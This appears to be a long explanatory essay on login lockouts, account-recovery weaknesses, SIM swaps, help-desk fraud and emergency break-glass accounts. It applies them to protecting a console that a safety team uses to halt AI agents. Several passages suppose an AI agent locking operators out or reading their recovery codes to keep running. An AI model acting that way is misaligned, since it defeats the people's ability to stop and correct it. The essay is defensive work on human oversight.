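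Passwords were harder to guess than PINs. In a sample of 10,000 leaked LinkedIn passwords, 100 guesses found 1.9%. An attacker who knows something about the victim does far better. The language models in Zou, An and Wang's *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (2025) used personal details to guess the passwords of between 12.5% and 31.6% of ordinary users within 100 attempts, depending on the dataset. In *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, Li and Wang (2026) started from a password the victim had used on another site. Within 100 guesses, they found the different password the victim used on the target site for 25.4% of ordinary users and 10.3% of security-conscious ones.

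The results for security-conscious users are probably the better guide to a safety team, though the team may do better if its passwords are long and come from a password manager. But these results leave out people who reuse exactly the same password. Li and Wang cite estimates that 20% to 59% of users do this. An attacker with a leaked copy of such a password needs only one attempt, so no usable limit can stop him.

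### Where there is nothing to guess

Long random secrets don't need a limit on failed attempts. NIST requires one for out-of-band codes only if they are shorter than 64 bits. At a million guesses a second, an attacker would need almost 300,000 years on average to find a random 64-bit secret. The private key in a hardware security key is even longer, so limiting failed guesses at it would add no protection.

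Schneier, in *Strong Web Passwords*, quotes a 2007 paper by Florêncio, Herley and Coskun, who found that a password of about 20 bits (one of about a million equally likely passwords) is enough to protect a single account from guessing if the service locks it after three failures. They add that even a much stronger password does nothing against a fake login page or software that records keystrokes. A thief who steals the password can enter it correctly the first time, without adding to the count of failed attempts. The same is true of an attacker who uses a stolen token or a help-desk reset.

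In another attack, the thief already has the password and sends approval requests to the owner's phone until she accepts one to make them stop. The password he enters is correct, so a counter of failed passwords stays at zero. NIST no longer accepts logins that only ask the owner to compare codes and approve, and it recommends a separate limit on how many requests a service sends.

An attacker who steals the service's password database can also guess on his own computers, where the service's counter doesn't apply. *SafeKeeper* tries to prevent this by moving a step of the password check into protected hardware on the server. The hardware limits how often anyone, including the server's operators, can run that step for each account. It allows a fixed number of attempts in each period, with no forced wait between them, so a user who mistypes can try again immediately.

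### Counters in hardware

An ordinary counter of failed attempts is a number in a database, so an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's permissions, can reset it to zero. Hardware can make resetting it much harder.

Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* describes how users can restore their saved passwords, which Apple calls a keychain, on a new device. Apple holds an encrypted escrow record from which a user can restore the keychain. To retrieve the record, she logs in to her iCloud account, answers a text message sent to her registered phone number and enters a separate security code. A group of hardware security modules, which are devices built to guard keys, checks the code without sending it to Apple. Each module also independently checks that she has attempts left. The group unlocks the record and sends it to her device only if a majority of the modules agree.

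Anyone trying to recover a keychain from Apple has ten attempts. After several failures the record locks, and the person must call Apple's support staff to be allowed to continue. After the tenth failure, the hardware security modules destroy the record and, in Apple's words, "the keychain is lost forever". A persuasive caller can get the remaining attempts from the support staff, but the staff cannot raise the total above ten.

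Apple has also made it hard for its own employees to change the limit, which is part of the modules' firmware, the built-in software that runs them. Apple has destroyed the access cards that would allow anyone to alter the firmware. If somebody tries anyway, the modules delete their private key, and users lose any records that depended on it. Those users receive a message and can enrol again, which presumably helps only those who still have their passwords on a device.

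An attacker who gets ten attempts at a random six-digit code has a 0.001% chance of guessing it. If people choose security codes the way they choose phone PINs, the chance is closer to 6.5%. Even if the hardware enforces the limit perfectly, someone with an obvious code can still be exposed.

Phones use the same approach. Markert and colleagues explain that an attacker has to guess on the phone itself, because its encryption key depends on both the PIN and protected hardware, and that restarting the phone doesn't cancel the delays. According to Apple's guide, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple’s Platform Security Guide Places Greater Emphasis on Vertical Integration*, newer iPhones erase the protected data once an attacker exceeds the limit. However, Markert and colleagues mention tools from Cellebrite and GrayShift that exploit vulnerabilities to get past the limits, usually on particular devices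 or software versions.

Destroying the secret after ten failed attempts is reasonable for a backup of somebody's passwords, because the loss falls on one person and may be better than a theft. It would be a poor rule for a safety team's last means of stopping its agents, because an attacker who couldn't guess the code could still use up the attempts, and the agents would keep running.

Where the count is kept also determines who can use up the attempts. Anyone on the internet can use up the attempts on a login page by sending wrong passwords, but an attacker can exhaust the PIN attempts on a hardware key only with the key itself, or perhaps with control of the computer it is plugged into.

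### Locking out the owner

An attacker who fails to guess a password may still be able to use a cap on failed attempts to block the account's owner. Willison (2004), in *Defending web applications against dictionary attacks*, objected that locking an account after three failures lets malicious strangers lock other people out "armed only with their username".

Usernames are rarely secret. Liu, Squires and colleagues point out in *Account Lockouts* that an attacker can often work them out from email addresses. According to dxw, WordPress tells visitors by default whether a username exists.

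In *Account Lockouts*, the same team examined 2,066 organisations, concentrating on Microsoft services. Between 58% and 77% had login pages on which a stranger could lock accounts. A completely successful attack needed only 13 kilobytes of traffic a second, which a home internet connection can easily send. Single sign-on, in which one login opens many applications, makes the attack worse, because a locked account shuts its owner out of all of them.

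Unlocking accounts automatically doesn't stop an attacker from keeping the owner out. As *CompChall* (2011) observes, the attacker can lock the account again each time. If five failures lock it for half an hour, 240 attempts a day are enough to keep the owner out almost permanently. Without an overall limit as well, the same attempts add up to 87,600 guesses a year, which gives an 8.8% chance of finding a fixed, random six-digit PIN.

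Locking accounts until somebody intervenes costs money because users have to call for help. *CompChall* cites a news report that eBay had avoided account locking because of the cost of running customer support centres.

### Hard lockouts, growing delays and known devices

A *hard lockout* disables the account or authenticator after a fixed number of failures. It gives the firmest limit on guessing, but it also affects honest users who mistype, and many organisations have set the number at three without much evidence. *You Have Three Tries Before Lockout* explains that the number is difficult to test in practice because a failed attempt may come from an owner trying to remember or from an intruder, and nobody wants to run an experiment that might let intruders in. The paper instead simulates an organisation's users and attackers, and concludes that three attempts "might well be too stringent".

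In *Ten Strikes and You're Out* (2003), Brostoff and Sasse studied ten weeks of logs from 386 users on a system that didn't apply the usual limit of three failed attempts. Only 10% of login attempts failed. They predicted that raising the limit from three to ten could cut requests for password reminders by up to 44%.

That figure is a forecast for one system in 2003, not a trial result, but it shows that failures come in runs. If each attempt failed independently with probability 10%, an honest user would fail three times in a row once in a thousand logins and ten times in a row once in ten billion, so a limit of ten would have eliminated almost all the reminders. Under the forecast, at least 56% would have remained, probably because someone who has forgotten her password will fail however many attempts she gets. A looser limit helps people who mistype or confuse two passwords, but those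 who have forgotten theirs need a recovery channel.

Growing delays between attempts let a user correct an early mistake quickly but slow down a long attack. According to Markert and colleagues, the iPhones and Android phones of the time both allowed five attempts with no wait. Ten guesses took an hour and 36 minutes on an iPhone but 30 seconds on Android. Android allowed 100 guesses in under 11 hours, but the next 100 took more than 66 days, an average of 16 hours each. In about an hour and a half, an attacker could guess 4.6% of four-digit PINs on an iPhone and 13.6% on Android.

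When a website responds to failed attempts by delaying further attempts on the whole account, it also delays the account's owner. A stranger who keeps the number of failed attempts close to the limit can make the owner wait an hour before each attempt, which in an emergency is much the same as a lockout. On a phone, an attacker would have to be holding the device to do this.

An *exemption for known devices* addresses this more directly. After a successful login, the service stores a secret token on the user's computer. It counts attempts with the token separately from those without it, so failed attempts from unknown devices can't lock the user out of a known one. Liu and colleagues propose token-based measures that leave an organisation's older systems unchanged, and in their own tests the measures worked with little extra load.

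The exemption for known devices doesn't help when the operator can't use her usual computer. If she borrows a laptop, it falls under the limit for unknown devices, and an attacker may already have used up those attempts. A thief who takes her usual computer gets a separate allowance of attempts, so the service still needs a limit for known devices.

*DALock* (2020) proposes a scheme meant to distinguish honest mistakes from attacks by counting failures and also adding up the estimated popularity of the wrong passwords. An operator who mistypes a long password adds very little to the total, because almost nobody uses the mistyped version, while an attacker who tries "123456" adds much more. In one simulation, the attacker succeeded against 0.05% of accounts, compared with 1% under a limit of ten failures. Unwanted lockouts fell to 0.08%, compared with 4% under a limit of three. But the lockout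 figures cover only accounts that nobody was attacking, and under this scheme someone who wants to lock out an operator can do it faster by typing popular passwords.

Services can also reduce the number of failed attempts by legitimate users. NIST recommends an option to display the password as the user types it, and allows services to ignore a stray space at either end. But accepting more kinds of mistake also makes more of an attacker's guesses count as correct. *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies* found 273 sites that tolerated typing errors, and warns that this makes it easier to reuse passwords stolen elsewhere.

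### Choosing a limit for the stop console

The console's login needs both a password and a hardware key, so guessing the password helps only a thief who also has the key. In the earlier calculation, the chance that a thief had a given member's key was 2% a year. If 100 guesses at that member's password succeed 1.9% of the time, guessing adds less than 0.04 percentage points to the console's yearly risk of 2.39%. Even at the 10.3% success rate that Li and Wang reached against security-conscious users, it would add only about 0.2 points.

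Locking accounts after three failures could keep an operator out during an emergency. Suppose the team has to stop an agent urgently four times a year, and an operator under pressure has a 1% chance of entering the password wrongly three times in a row. The limit would then have about a 4% chance each year of locking her out during an emergency. On the lower estimate of guessing risk, that is at least 100 times as much as the stricter limit could reduce the chance of a break-in.

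The stricter limit is still worth having if a break-in would do well over 100 times as much harm as a lockout. That is possible, since an intruder might restart agents or widen their permissions. The harm from a lockout depends on who is on duty. If a colleague can log in and halt the agent, locking out one operator may delay the halt by a minute. If the operator is alone on a night shift, the delay may be an hour, during which an agent could delete records or place thousands of orders.

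Deliberate lockouts are more worrying, because they can affect the whole team at once. With a limit of three failed attempts, an attacker can disable 20 operators' accounts by entering 60 wrong passwords, and raising the limit to 100 increases that to only 2,000. An AI agent that can reach the login page and read the company's email directory could do this without any special permissions. Putting the login page behind the company's private network would keep out strangers but not an agent already on it, and operators would then need that network to log in during an emergency.

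A better design would replace the password that the service checks centrally with a PIN that unlocks each operator's hardware key. The key itself would count failed attempts and lock after ten. A stranger on the internet couldn't use up those attempts. A thief with the key would have ten guesses, with a 0.001% chance of success if the company assigns random six-digit PINs, but perhaps 6.5% if operators choose their own. An operator who used up all ten attempts would need a second key nearby.

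If the company keeps its passwords, a limit near NIST's maximum, with short delays and separate counts for known devices, would probably suit this console better than a lockout after three failed attempts. The console should also alert the team to repeated failures long before they reach the limit. Under NIST's rule, every operator whose authenticator is disabled has to attach it again. If an attacker locks out all 20 operators, the help desk will be dealing with many anxious callers who can't log in, and an impostor who claims to be one of them will be easy to believe.

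## Reset paths: email, phone, recovery codes and the help desk

An operator who has reached the lockout limit needs a reset, and an impostor will claim to need one too. Neither can log in, so the service must tell them apart some other way. *Lost & Found* (Rao and Sonkeri, 2025) calls account recovery "insecure by design" because a service can't verify that a request is genuine and doesn't control the mailbox or phone that receives the code.

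### From the request to the old sessions

A full reset has five steps. Somebody requests it, proves who they are and gets a new authenticator. The service then notifies the owner and closes any existing sessions.

Rao and Sonkeri audited these steps on popular websites and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. They chose 25 free, English-language sites with multi-factor login from the top 200 on a research ranking, excluding the first 13, and reported results for 22 of them. All 22 had at least one weakness, and the audit found 15 kinds, ranging from a missing activity log to a full takeover. The presentation doesn't give the number of sites with each kind, so the audit is more useful for identifying possible weaknesses than for estimating how common they are.

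Anyone can request a reset, because a person who needs one can't log in first. If a site doesn't limit these requests, a stranger who knows only the account owner's email address can flood her with recovery messages, or make so many requests that the service blocks her account as suspicious. An attacker may therefore be able to lock an operator out through reset requests alone.

An automated service usually checks identity by sending a code or link to an address that the owner registered earlier and accepting whoever returns it. Some sites never verify that address, so if a user mistypes it, the code may go to a stranger, who can then take over the account. Codes can also stay valid for too long. Rao and Sonkeri's examples of bad practice include tokens that last a week and tokens that still work after being used. NIST allows ten minutes for a code sent by text message or voice call and 24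 hours for one sent by email. It also requires the service to confirm a new recovery address by sending a code there first.

A reset should replace the old password, but some sites let the user skip the change or choose the same password. An intruder who controls the owner's mailbox can then get in while her password keeps working, so she has no reason to suspect anything. Other sites ask for no second factor during the reset. The owner and the intruder can then take turns resetting the password until one of them replaces the recovery address. The intruder has an advantage because he knows from the start that they are competing for the account.

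If a site asks for the second factor at login but not during a password reset, an intruder who controls only the owner's email can't log in. But he can reset the password repeatedly, locking the owner out each time until she resets it again. That could still be serious for a safety team, because an attacker who wants an agent to keep running only has to keep the operators out of the console.

The notice to the owner often goes by email, which the intruder may control, and some sites send no alert when a user changes certain security settings. NIST requires services to support at least two notification addresses per account and to send notice of any recovery to all of them except postal addresses. For accounts with the strongest logins, the service must also send a letter. Each notice must explain what to do if the recipient didn't request the reset. A letter may expose a fraud days later,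 but the intruder could have halted the fleet by then.

A new password doesn't necessarily end old sessions. An intruder who is already in the account may stay there after the owner resets the password. If the intruder made the reset, the owner's session may continue and she may notice nothing. Rao and Sonkeri recommend closing every other session when a reset is completed, but not when it is only requested, since otherwise any stranger could log the owner out by requesting one.

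With a central login, one command may not close every session because, as NIST points out, sessions at the identity provider and at each application end independently. An intruder could lose his session at the identity provider and keep the one on the stop console. But if resets close every session, a fraudulent one would log out an operator who was halting an agent, although she would at least know at once that something was wrong.

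### Email in place of a second factor

In *We've Disabled MFA for You*, Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when users of multi-factor authentication (MFA) lose their second factor. They first read the public help pages of 1,303 sites that offered MFA. Of these, 491 (37.7%) told users to contact support and 451 (34.6%) offered backup codes. Another 321 (24.6%) did not explain recovery on their public pages, where users who can't log in would need it.

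In August and September 2022, the researchers opened accounts on 71 sites and turned on multi-factor login. They waited a week, then tried to get back in as if they had lost the second factor and any backup codes. If a site had no automatic recovery procedure, they wrote to its support staff that they had lost a backpack with their phone and wallet. They regained access to 37 accounts (52.1%) and lost access to 30 (42.3%). The other four sites never answered.

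Amft and colleagues found that access to the mailbox could replace the second factor on 26 of the 71 sites (36.6%), although they put it at almost half in their discussion. They still knew every password, which an attacker would also need unless email could reset it. Wang and colleagues found that it can on most sites, so the mailbox may be all an attacker needs on some of the 26.

Ten sites accepted facts about the account, such as its opening date or usual login location, and someone with access to the user's mailbox could have looked some of these up. Four restored access immediately without asking any questions. Support staff also drew opposite conclusions when an account had barely been used. Some let the researchers in because the account held nothing worth protecting, while others refused because the owner could open a new one.

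Sites' stated recovery policies did not reliably match what they did. Nine sites restored access after explicitly warning that they would not. Of the 39 sites where the researchers had stored backup codes, 22 let them back in without one. A company that wants to know how strong its own reset process is should have someone try to get past it, because its staff may follow a looser procedure than the written one.

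The 30 lost accounts are the other kind of failure, because recovery shut out the researchers, who really were the owners. Thirteen sites wanted an identity card, a bank receipt or something similar, which the researchers refused to send, so a more willing owner might have got in. Ten required the original factor or the backup the user had set up. On six, the researchers could not reach support, in some cases because the site helped only paying customers.

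These were free accounts on consumer services, and Amft and colleagues picked 16 of the sites by hand, some of them for their unusual recovery procedures. So the percentages are not estimates for the whole web, let alone for a company's internal systems. But Gerlitz and colleagues also regained about half of their accounts in a similar study, which Amft and colleagues cite.

Operators of the stop console probably open their company mail through the same identity provider as everything else, so an operator who can't log in can't read the email with her recovery code either. An intruder with a stolen mail session can read it, and so can an AI agent if the company has given it permission to read and sort her mail.

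### When the phone number moves

A carrier delivers text messages to whichever phone holds the SIM card linked to the number. When a customer loses her phone, the carrier links her number to a new card. In a fraud known as a SIM swap, an impostor persuades the carrier to link her number to his own card, and then receives her calls and texts, including any recovery codes. The carrier's customer service is therefore part of the reset path of every account that uses the number for recovery.

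*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) tested how well five US carriers checked requests to move a phone number to a new SIM card. The researchers opened ten prepaid accounts with each carrier and used each account for at least a week. Between May and July 2019, research assistants then phoned the carriers and asked for a swap, playing an attacker who knew little more than the victim's name and phone number. They followed a script, and when they couldn't answer a question, they gave a wrong answer or said they had forgotten. The carriers moved the number in 39 of 50 cases.

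| Carrier | Successful swaps | What the carrier accepted as proof |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 of 10 | Last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 of 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 of 10 | Recent calls (9), last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 of 10 | Nothing |
| US Mobile | 3 of 10 | Nothing |

A stranger could influence the records of recent calls and payments without logging in to the account, so these details were less private than they seem. Callers also needed to pass only one check, however many they had already failed. In weakest-link terms, the carriers had joined their questions with OR, so each extra question gave an impostor another chance.

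In the nine swaps at Tracfone and US Mobile, staff moved the number even though the caller had passed no check. Lee and colleagues infer that the carriers' systems didn't enforce one. Training alone won't reliably prevent this. A company's help desk would be safer if its software blocked each reset until it had itself confirmed the caller's proof.

The results cover prepaid accounts in 2019. The team also tried one contract account at each of three carriers and saw tentative signs of stronger checks. However, real fraudsters may use persuasion and stolen personal data, and the assistants used neither.

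T-Mobile told the team in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records as proof of identity. In November 2023, according to Lee and colleagues, the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, adopted rules that require carriers to improve their customer authentication. Its acting chair had earlier cited the study as finding that four out of five SIM-swap attempts in the United States succeed, which is a broad conclusion to draw from 50 prepaid test accounts. Some of the 2019 failures happened because staff skipped the identity check, so a new test would be needed to show whether the rules have worked.

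The team also examined 145 websites that used codes sent by phone. On 17 of them, anyone who controlled the phone number could take over the account without any other credential, because a text message both reset the password and served as the second factor. Control of a phone number is therefore at best part of the proof of identity needed from operators who can stop a fleet of agents.

### A call to the help desk

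Clorox, the US maker of cleaning products, says hackers got into its network in August 2023 by calling its help desk and asking for credentials. It is suing Cognizant, which ran the help desk, for $380 million in a California court. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) attributes the attack to the group Scattered Spider.

Clorox alleges that help desk staff reset passwords for an intruder without asking for an employee number, a manager's name or any other proof of identity. Its complaint includes partial transcripts of three of these conversations, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). In one call, the intruder says he can't connect because he has no password, and the employee offers to give him one.

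Clorox says that over several calls, Cognizant's staff reset passwords for Okta, an identity provider, and helped the attackers reset multi-factor authentication, SecurityWeek reports. If so, the attackers obtained replacements for both factors. Clorox's procedure also called for confirmation emails after a reset, according to Security Boulevard. About $50 million of Clorox's claim is for remedial work, Insurance Journal reports.

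Cognizant denies responsibility, saying Clorox hired it for a narrow scope of help-desk services, which it "reasonably performed". In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, it also blames Clorox's "inept internal cyber security system". In March 2026 a judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

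Asking for an employee number or a manager's name would have been a weak check, because many colleagues know who an employee's manager is and an outsider can often find out. If the transcripts are accurate, the staff didn't ask for either, and the reset software didn't stop them from skipping the check.

Whoever wins the case, Cognizant has a fair point that one fraudulent reset shouldn't be enough to cause damage on this scale. For a stop console, whether it is depends largely on what the account can do after login. The console's owner also can't rely on a contract to make good the loss, and compensation years later won't stop an agent that is deleting records now. Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* reports that Clorox's agreement capped damages but made exceptions for gross negligence and data-related obligations, so the court declined to strike the $380 million claim at the outset.

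### NIST's recovery rules by level

NIST bases its requirements for account recovery on two grades, each from 1 to 3. The first is for the strength of the login. At level 1 a single factor may be enough, while level 3 requires a cryptographic key that nobody can copy out of its hardware. The second is for how thoroughly the organisation checked the user's identity when she enrolled. Level 3 requires a supervised session on site and a biometric sample.

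| Account | Minimum for recovery |
|---|---|
| Login level 1 | One recovery code |
| Login level 2 | Two recovery codes from different kinds of source, or one code and an authenticator that still works, or a repeated identity check |
| Login level 3, identity level 1 or 2 | The same as for login level 2 |
| Login level 3, identity level 3 | A biometric comparison with the sample taken on site |

The three kinds of recovery code are those the user saved in advance, those the service sends to one of her registered addresses, and those it sends to a contact she named earlier. A code sent by email and another sent by text message count as one kind, since both go to her own addresses. The organisation can recheck her identity only if it has checked it before.

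The third row of the table should worry console owners, because an organisation can follow these rules exactly and still have a level 3 login that somebody can bypass with two much weaker secrets. Suppose an operator logs in with a password and a hardware key that together meet level 3, but the company checked her identity only to level 2. She can then recover the account with her password and a code from her mailbox. A thief who has both can do the same without the hardware key.

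The company can exceed these minimum requirements. It could refuse emailed codes for the console or check its operators' identities on site, which is easier for 20 employees than for a million customers. It also has to write its own rules for the help desk.

### Making a reset harder to abuse

*Saved recovery codes* avoid both the carrier and the help desk. NIST requires at least 64 random bits, far too many to guess, and intends users to keep the code offline, for example on paper. Once someone has used a code, the service must cancel it and issue another. The code is as safe as the place where the operator keeps it, but it protects the account only if the service accepts nothing weaker. On the 22 sites that let Amft and colleagues in without their stored codes, the codes added no protection.

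People also lose codes or never save them. Only six of the 39 sites in that study tried to check during setup that users had saved their codes. The consequences are worst on end-to-end encrypted services, where the provider can't read its users' data and so can't restore it. Blessing, Hugenroth and colleagues report in *SoK* that most of these services leave users to store a recovery key by hand. Losing a console code does less harm because the company can always give the operator a new account, though the delay may still be too long in an emergency.

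*Repeated identity checks*, if done in person, are probably the best protection against a remote impostor. Checks by document or video are less reliable. Amft and colleagues note that hackers have defeated video identification, that not everyone has an identity card, and that a thief may take the card along with the phone. They add that many websites know too little about a user for an identity card to prove that the account is hers. An employer doesn't have this problem, since it knows who its operators are and their colleagues can recognise them.

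Security questions about personal facts are an unreliable way to recover an account. In a 2009 study by Schechter and colleagues, which Amft and colleagues cite, users' acquaintances guessed the answers in 17% of attempts, and 20% of users forgot their own answers within six months.

In a *call-back*, the help-desk employee hangs up and dials the number the company already has on file. An impostor then has to control the operator's phone as well as sound convincing. If only one in ten impostors who could deceive the help desk can also control the phone, the call-back makes the reset ten times stronger, as in the earlier example.

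The estimate assumes that the phone number on file for the call-back is correct. An impostor might persuade someone to change it, so a new number should not work for resets immediately. A SIM swap could also redirect the call to the impostor. An honest operator who has lost her phone can't receive the call, and she may have lost her authenticator with it. A desk telephone in a guarded control room would avoid some of these problems, at least for operators who are on site.

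*A second approver*, such as a colleague or manager, can confirm that the operator asked for the reset. The approver has to be a different person with a separate way of receiving the request. On two sites, Amft and colleagues could approve their own reset because the test account had no other members and the approval request went to the same address from which they had asked for the reset. An administrator who is the only owner of a company account might be in the same position.

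NIST's version of this is the recovery contact, who receives a code and passes it on to the user. A service may give the contact an extra 24 hours to do so. In a small laboratory study that Amft and colleagues cite, 17 of 19 users recovered an account with the help of people they trusted, though some users forgot whom they had chosen. NIST recommends a yearly reminder. Staff on a night shift may have more trouble reaching an approver than remembering who it is.

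*A waiting period with notice* gives the owner a chance to object. Three of the sites that Amft and colleagues tested waited 3 to 14 days before switching off the second factor, and sent several warnings to the account's email address in the meantime. A safety team of 20 can do better by alerting every member, because an intruder who controls one member's mailbox probably doesn't control the other 19.

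The wait needn't apply to every request. Lee and colleagues suggest that after failed checks, a carrier could delay the swap for 24 hours and notify the customer. An operator who passes the first check would not have to wait, and the team would have a day to notice an impostor who keeps trying questions after failing one. The delay would not stop an impostor who answers the first question correctly.

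*Risk scoring*, which looks for requests that don't fit the owner's habits, is weakest against people nearby. Some sites in Rao and Sonkeri's audit asked for no second factor when the request came from a trusted device, so somebody with access to the owner's computer and mailbox could lock her out permanently. Requests from an AI agent that works on an operator's own computer might look familiar in the same way. It is safer to keep the usual checks on every request and use the risk score only to add more to suspicious ones.

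Rao and Sonkeri recommend that every reset require two factors, and that the service verify them together, so that nobody can change the password after passing only one. That would prevent most of the takeovers they describe. An operator who has just lost one factor would then need two others that work, so she should have at least three.

### Which delays a safety team can afford

Each of these defences will sometimes lock out a real user. Blessing and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable, and they are right in the case of a customer who has lost her only phone. A safety team can better tolerate a lockout, because a colleague may be able to halt the agent while the operator waits for her reset.

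Suppose again that a team has to stop an agent urgently four times a year, and that each time there is a 1% chance that the operator on duty has lost her means of logging in. If she is alone and resets take a day, there is about a 4% chance each year that the wait will leave her unable to act in an emergency. In the earlier example, a day's wait with an alert to the whole team lowered the yearly risk of a break-in by about 1.5 percentage points. The wait is therefore worthwhile for a lone operator only if a break-in would do nearly three times as much harm as a stop that comes too late.

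With two operators on duty who lose access independently, the chance that neither can log in during an emergency is 0.04% a year, and the wait is clearly worthwhile. A spare hardware key in the building also helps. If it works 95% of the time when a lone operator needs it, it cuts her yearly chance of being locked out during an emergency from 4% to 0.2%. The key is much cheaper than a second night shift and also removes the pressure on the help desk to hurry.

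The company can set different waiting periods for different changes. A change to an operator's recovery address or registered phone number can usually wait several days, because hardly any emergency depends on it. A replacement key can wait a day if others on the shift can do her job. For the first day after a reset, the console might let her pause individual agents but not restart them, widen their permissions or change anybody's login. An impostor would then gain much less from a reset, though he could still disrupt the company's work by pausing agents.

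None of this helps if the whole team loses access at once, so the team needs credentials that it already holds and that work without a reset. If an attacker has locked out all 20 operators, or the identity provider is down, no colleague can step in, and a day's wait would leave the agents running unsupervised. A faster reset by telephone isn't a good answer either, because the requests would overwhelm the help desk, which may itself need the identity provider.

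## Emergency accounts and shared approval

A safety team with an emergency account can retrieve its credentials from a safe instead of waiting for a reset. But it is hard to keep the account secure from thieves and in working order through years when nobody needs it.

### Setting up an emergency account

Microsoft recommends that organizations using its identity provider, Entra ID, keep at least two emergency accounts, each with the powerful role of Global Administrator. A company might need one if a phone network fails and text-message codes stop arriving, or if its last active administrator has left.

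Many companies configure Entra to send users to a login server they run themselves. An emergency account shouldn't depend on that server, so Microsoft recommends creating it only in the cloud. The account should also use a different kind of authenticator from the one administrators use every day. If they normally approve logins in a phone app, the emergency account should have a hardware key, and nobody should register a personal phone for it.

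These steps make the account independent of the company's own systems but not of Entra, so it won't work if Entra goes down. The account would still help with lost phones or a mistaken setting, but a company whose stop console relies on Entra also needs a path outside it, such as the separate cloud account in the earlier example.

Entra's Conditional Access rules restrict who may log in and from which devices. A company might accept only its own laptops, and one wrong setting could then lock out every administrator. Microsoft therefore tells companies to exempt emergency accounts from these rules, so that somebody can still log in and correct the mistake. The accounts also need an exemption from automatic clean-up, because they normally go unused and software that removes inactive accounts could delete them.

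Each exemption also removes an obstacle for a thief, so the account's security depends more on the authenticator. The security company NVISO (2024) warned that from 15 October 2024 Microsoft would require multi-factor login from everyone using its main administration sites, including holders of emergency accounts. Until then, a company could log in to such an account with only a long password, kept in a sealed envelope. Microsoft now tells companies to use a passkey, or a digital certificate if they already have a system for issuing them.

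If an emergency account requires a hardware key, a thief can no longer get in by photographing the contents of the envelope. But an operator can't read the key to a colleague over the telephone, so somebody has to go to the safe. Microsoft recommends using fireproof safes in separate places that several authorised people can reach. If the team has two accounts and keeps each account's key in a different safe, it can lose one key or one building and still log in.

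Every login to an emergency account should set off an alert. Microsoft describes a rule that searches the login records at regular intervals and notifies the other administrators if it finds any such login. Reviewers then decide whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. If the search runs every five minutes, an intruder may have five minutes before anyone is notified, which is enough time to halt a fleet. The alert is more useful against slower damage, such as creating new accounts. It also has to reach people during an outage, when they can't open email that depends on the failed identity provider.

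Microsoft recommends that companies test the accounts at least every 90 days and whenever the IT staff changes. The testers log in, perform an administrative task and check that the alert fires. They also check that nobody has connected the account to a self-service password reset on a personal phone, because that might give an attacker an easier way in than the safe. Without these tests, a company may discover during a crisis that credentials have expired, accounts are disabled or alerts don't work, according to Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*.

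Testing the account more often greatly reduces the time it is out of order. If something breaks the account once every two years on average, and only a test reveals the fault, the account would be out of order about 21% of the time with one test a year and about 6% with a test every 90 days. To reach the 2% assumed in the earlier calculation, the company would have to test the account about once a month.

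### When recovery needs the system that failed

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services disappeared from the internet. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that the outage began during routine maintenance of its backbone, the private network that joins its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's capacity cut every connection in it. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug.

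A safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers tell other computers where to find its services. When these servers can't reach the data centres, they are designed to treat this as a sign of a faulty connection and stop announcing their own location. All of them had lost the backbone, so they all withdrew at once, and other computers couldn't find them even though they were still running.

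During the October 2021 Facebook outage, engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network, and many of their investigative tools needed DNS. The out-of-band network, meant for such outages, was also down, and Facebook didn't explain why. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees also lost company email and internal messaging, and that their digital badges stopped opening office doors.

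Engineers regained access only by going to the data centres in person. This took time because Facebook had designed the buildings to be hard to enter and the equipment to be hard to modify, even with physical access. After restoring the backbone, the engineers brought services back gradually because a sudden surge in traffic and power use could have caused new failures. Earlier drills helped them do this, although Facebook had never rehearsed losing the whole backbone.

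Facebook concluded that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That may be right for a social network, but the delay would do more harm for a safety team, because its agents would keep running. Building security slowed Facebook's recovery only because the backbone failure had also cut off all remote access. Remote access that survived such a failure would have saved more time than weaker building security, and it need not make the buildings easier to enter.

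Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 that shut out both customers and staff. According to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), it began when a change to database permissions made an automatic query return duplicate rows. The duplicates doubled the size of a file used to recognise bots. The file then exceeded a fixed limit, and the software that handles traffic began to fail across the network.

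Customers needed Cloudflare's dashboard to make urgent changes. The dashboard was mostly working, but most customers couldn't log in because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile had stopped loading. NIST suggests such tests to protect against deliberate lockouts, but here the test's failure locked out account owners.

Cloudflare also sells a login service called Access, which guards companies' internal applications. Most users who tried to log in through it failed, but those already logged in could carry on. At 13:05 UTC, about an hour and a half after the first errors, staff moved Access and a storage service it relied on to an older version of the traffic software, which reduced the failures. The dashboard recovered soon afterwards. Replacing the faulty file at 14:30 restored most traffic, but the dashboard struggled again from 14:40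 to 15:30 because so many people were trying to log in at once. Every service was back to normal at 17:06.

A month later, Cloudflare acknowledged in *Code Orange* (2025) that its staff had met the same problem. Its security systems had kept some of them from the tools they needed, in November and in a shorter outage on 5 December, and some internal systems had failed along with the network they were meant to repair. The company promised to remove these circular dependencies or provide quick ways to bypass them, to hold drills more often, and to revise its break-glass procedures, which temporarily give certain employees extra permissions.

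In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work. Previously, only a handful of people could use the emergency paths, which reached a limited set of tools. The company had now built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees had taken part in a drill on 7 April. A drill is weaker evidence than a real outage, but much better than a written procedure. Giving more people access to the emergency paths also gives intruders more people to rob or deceive.

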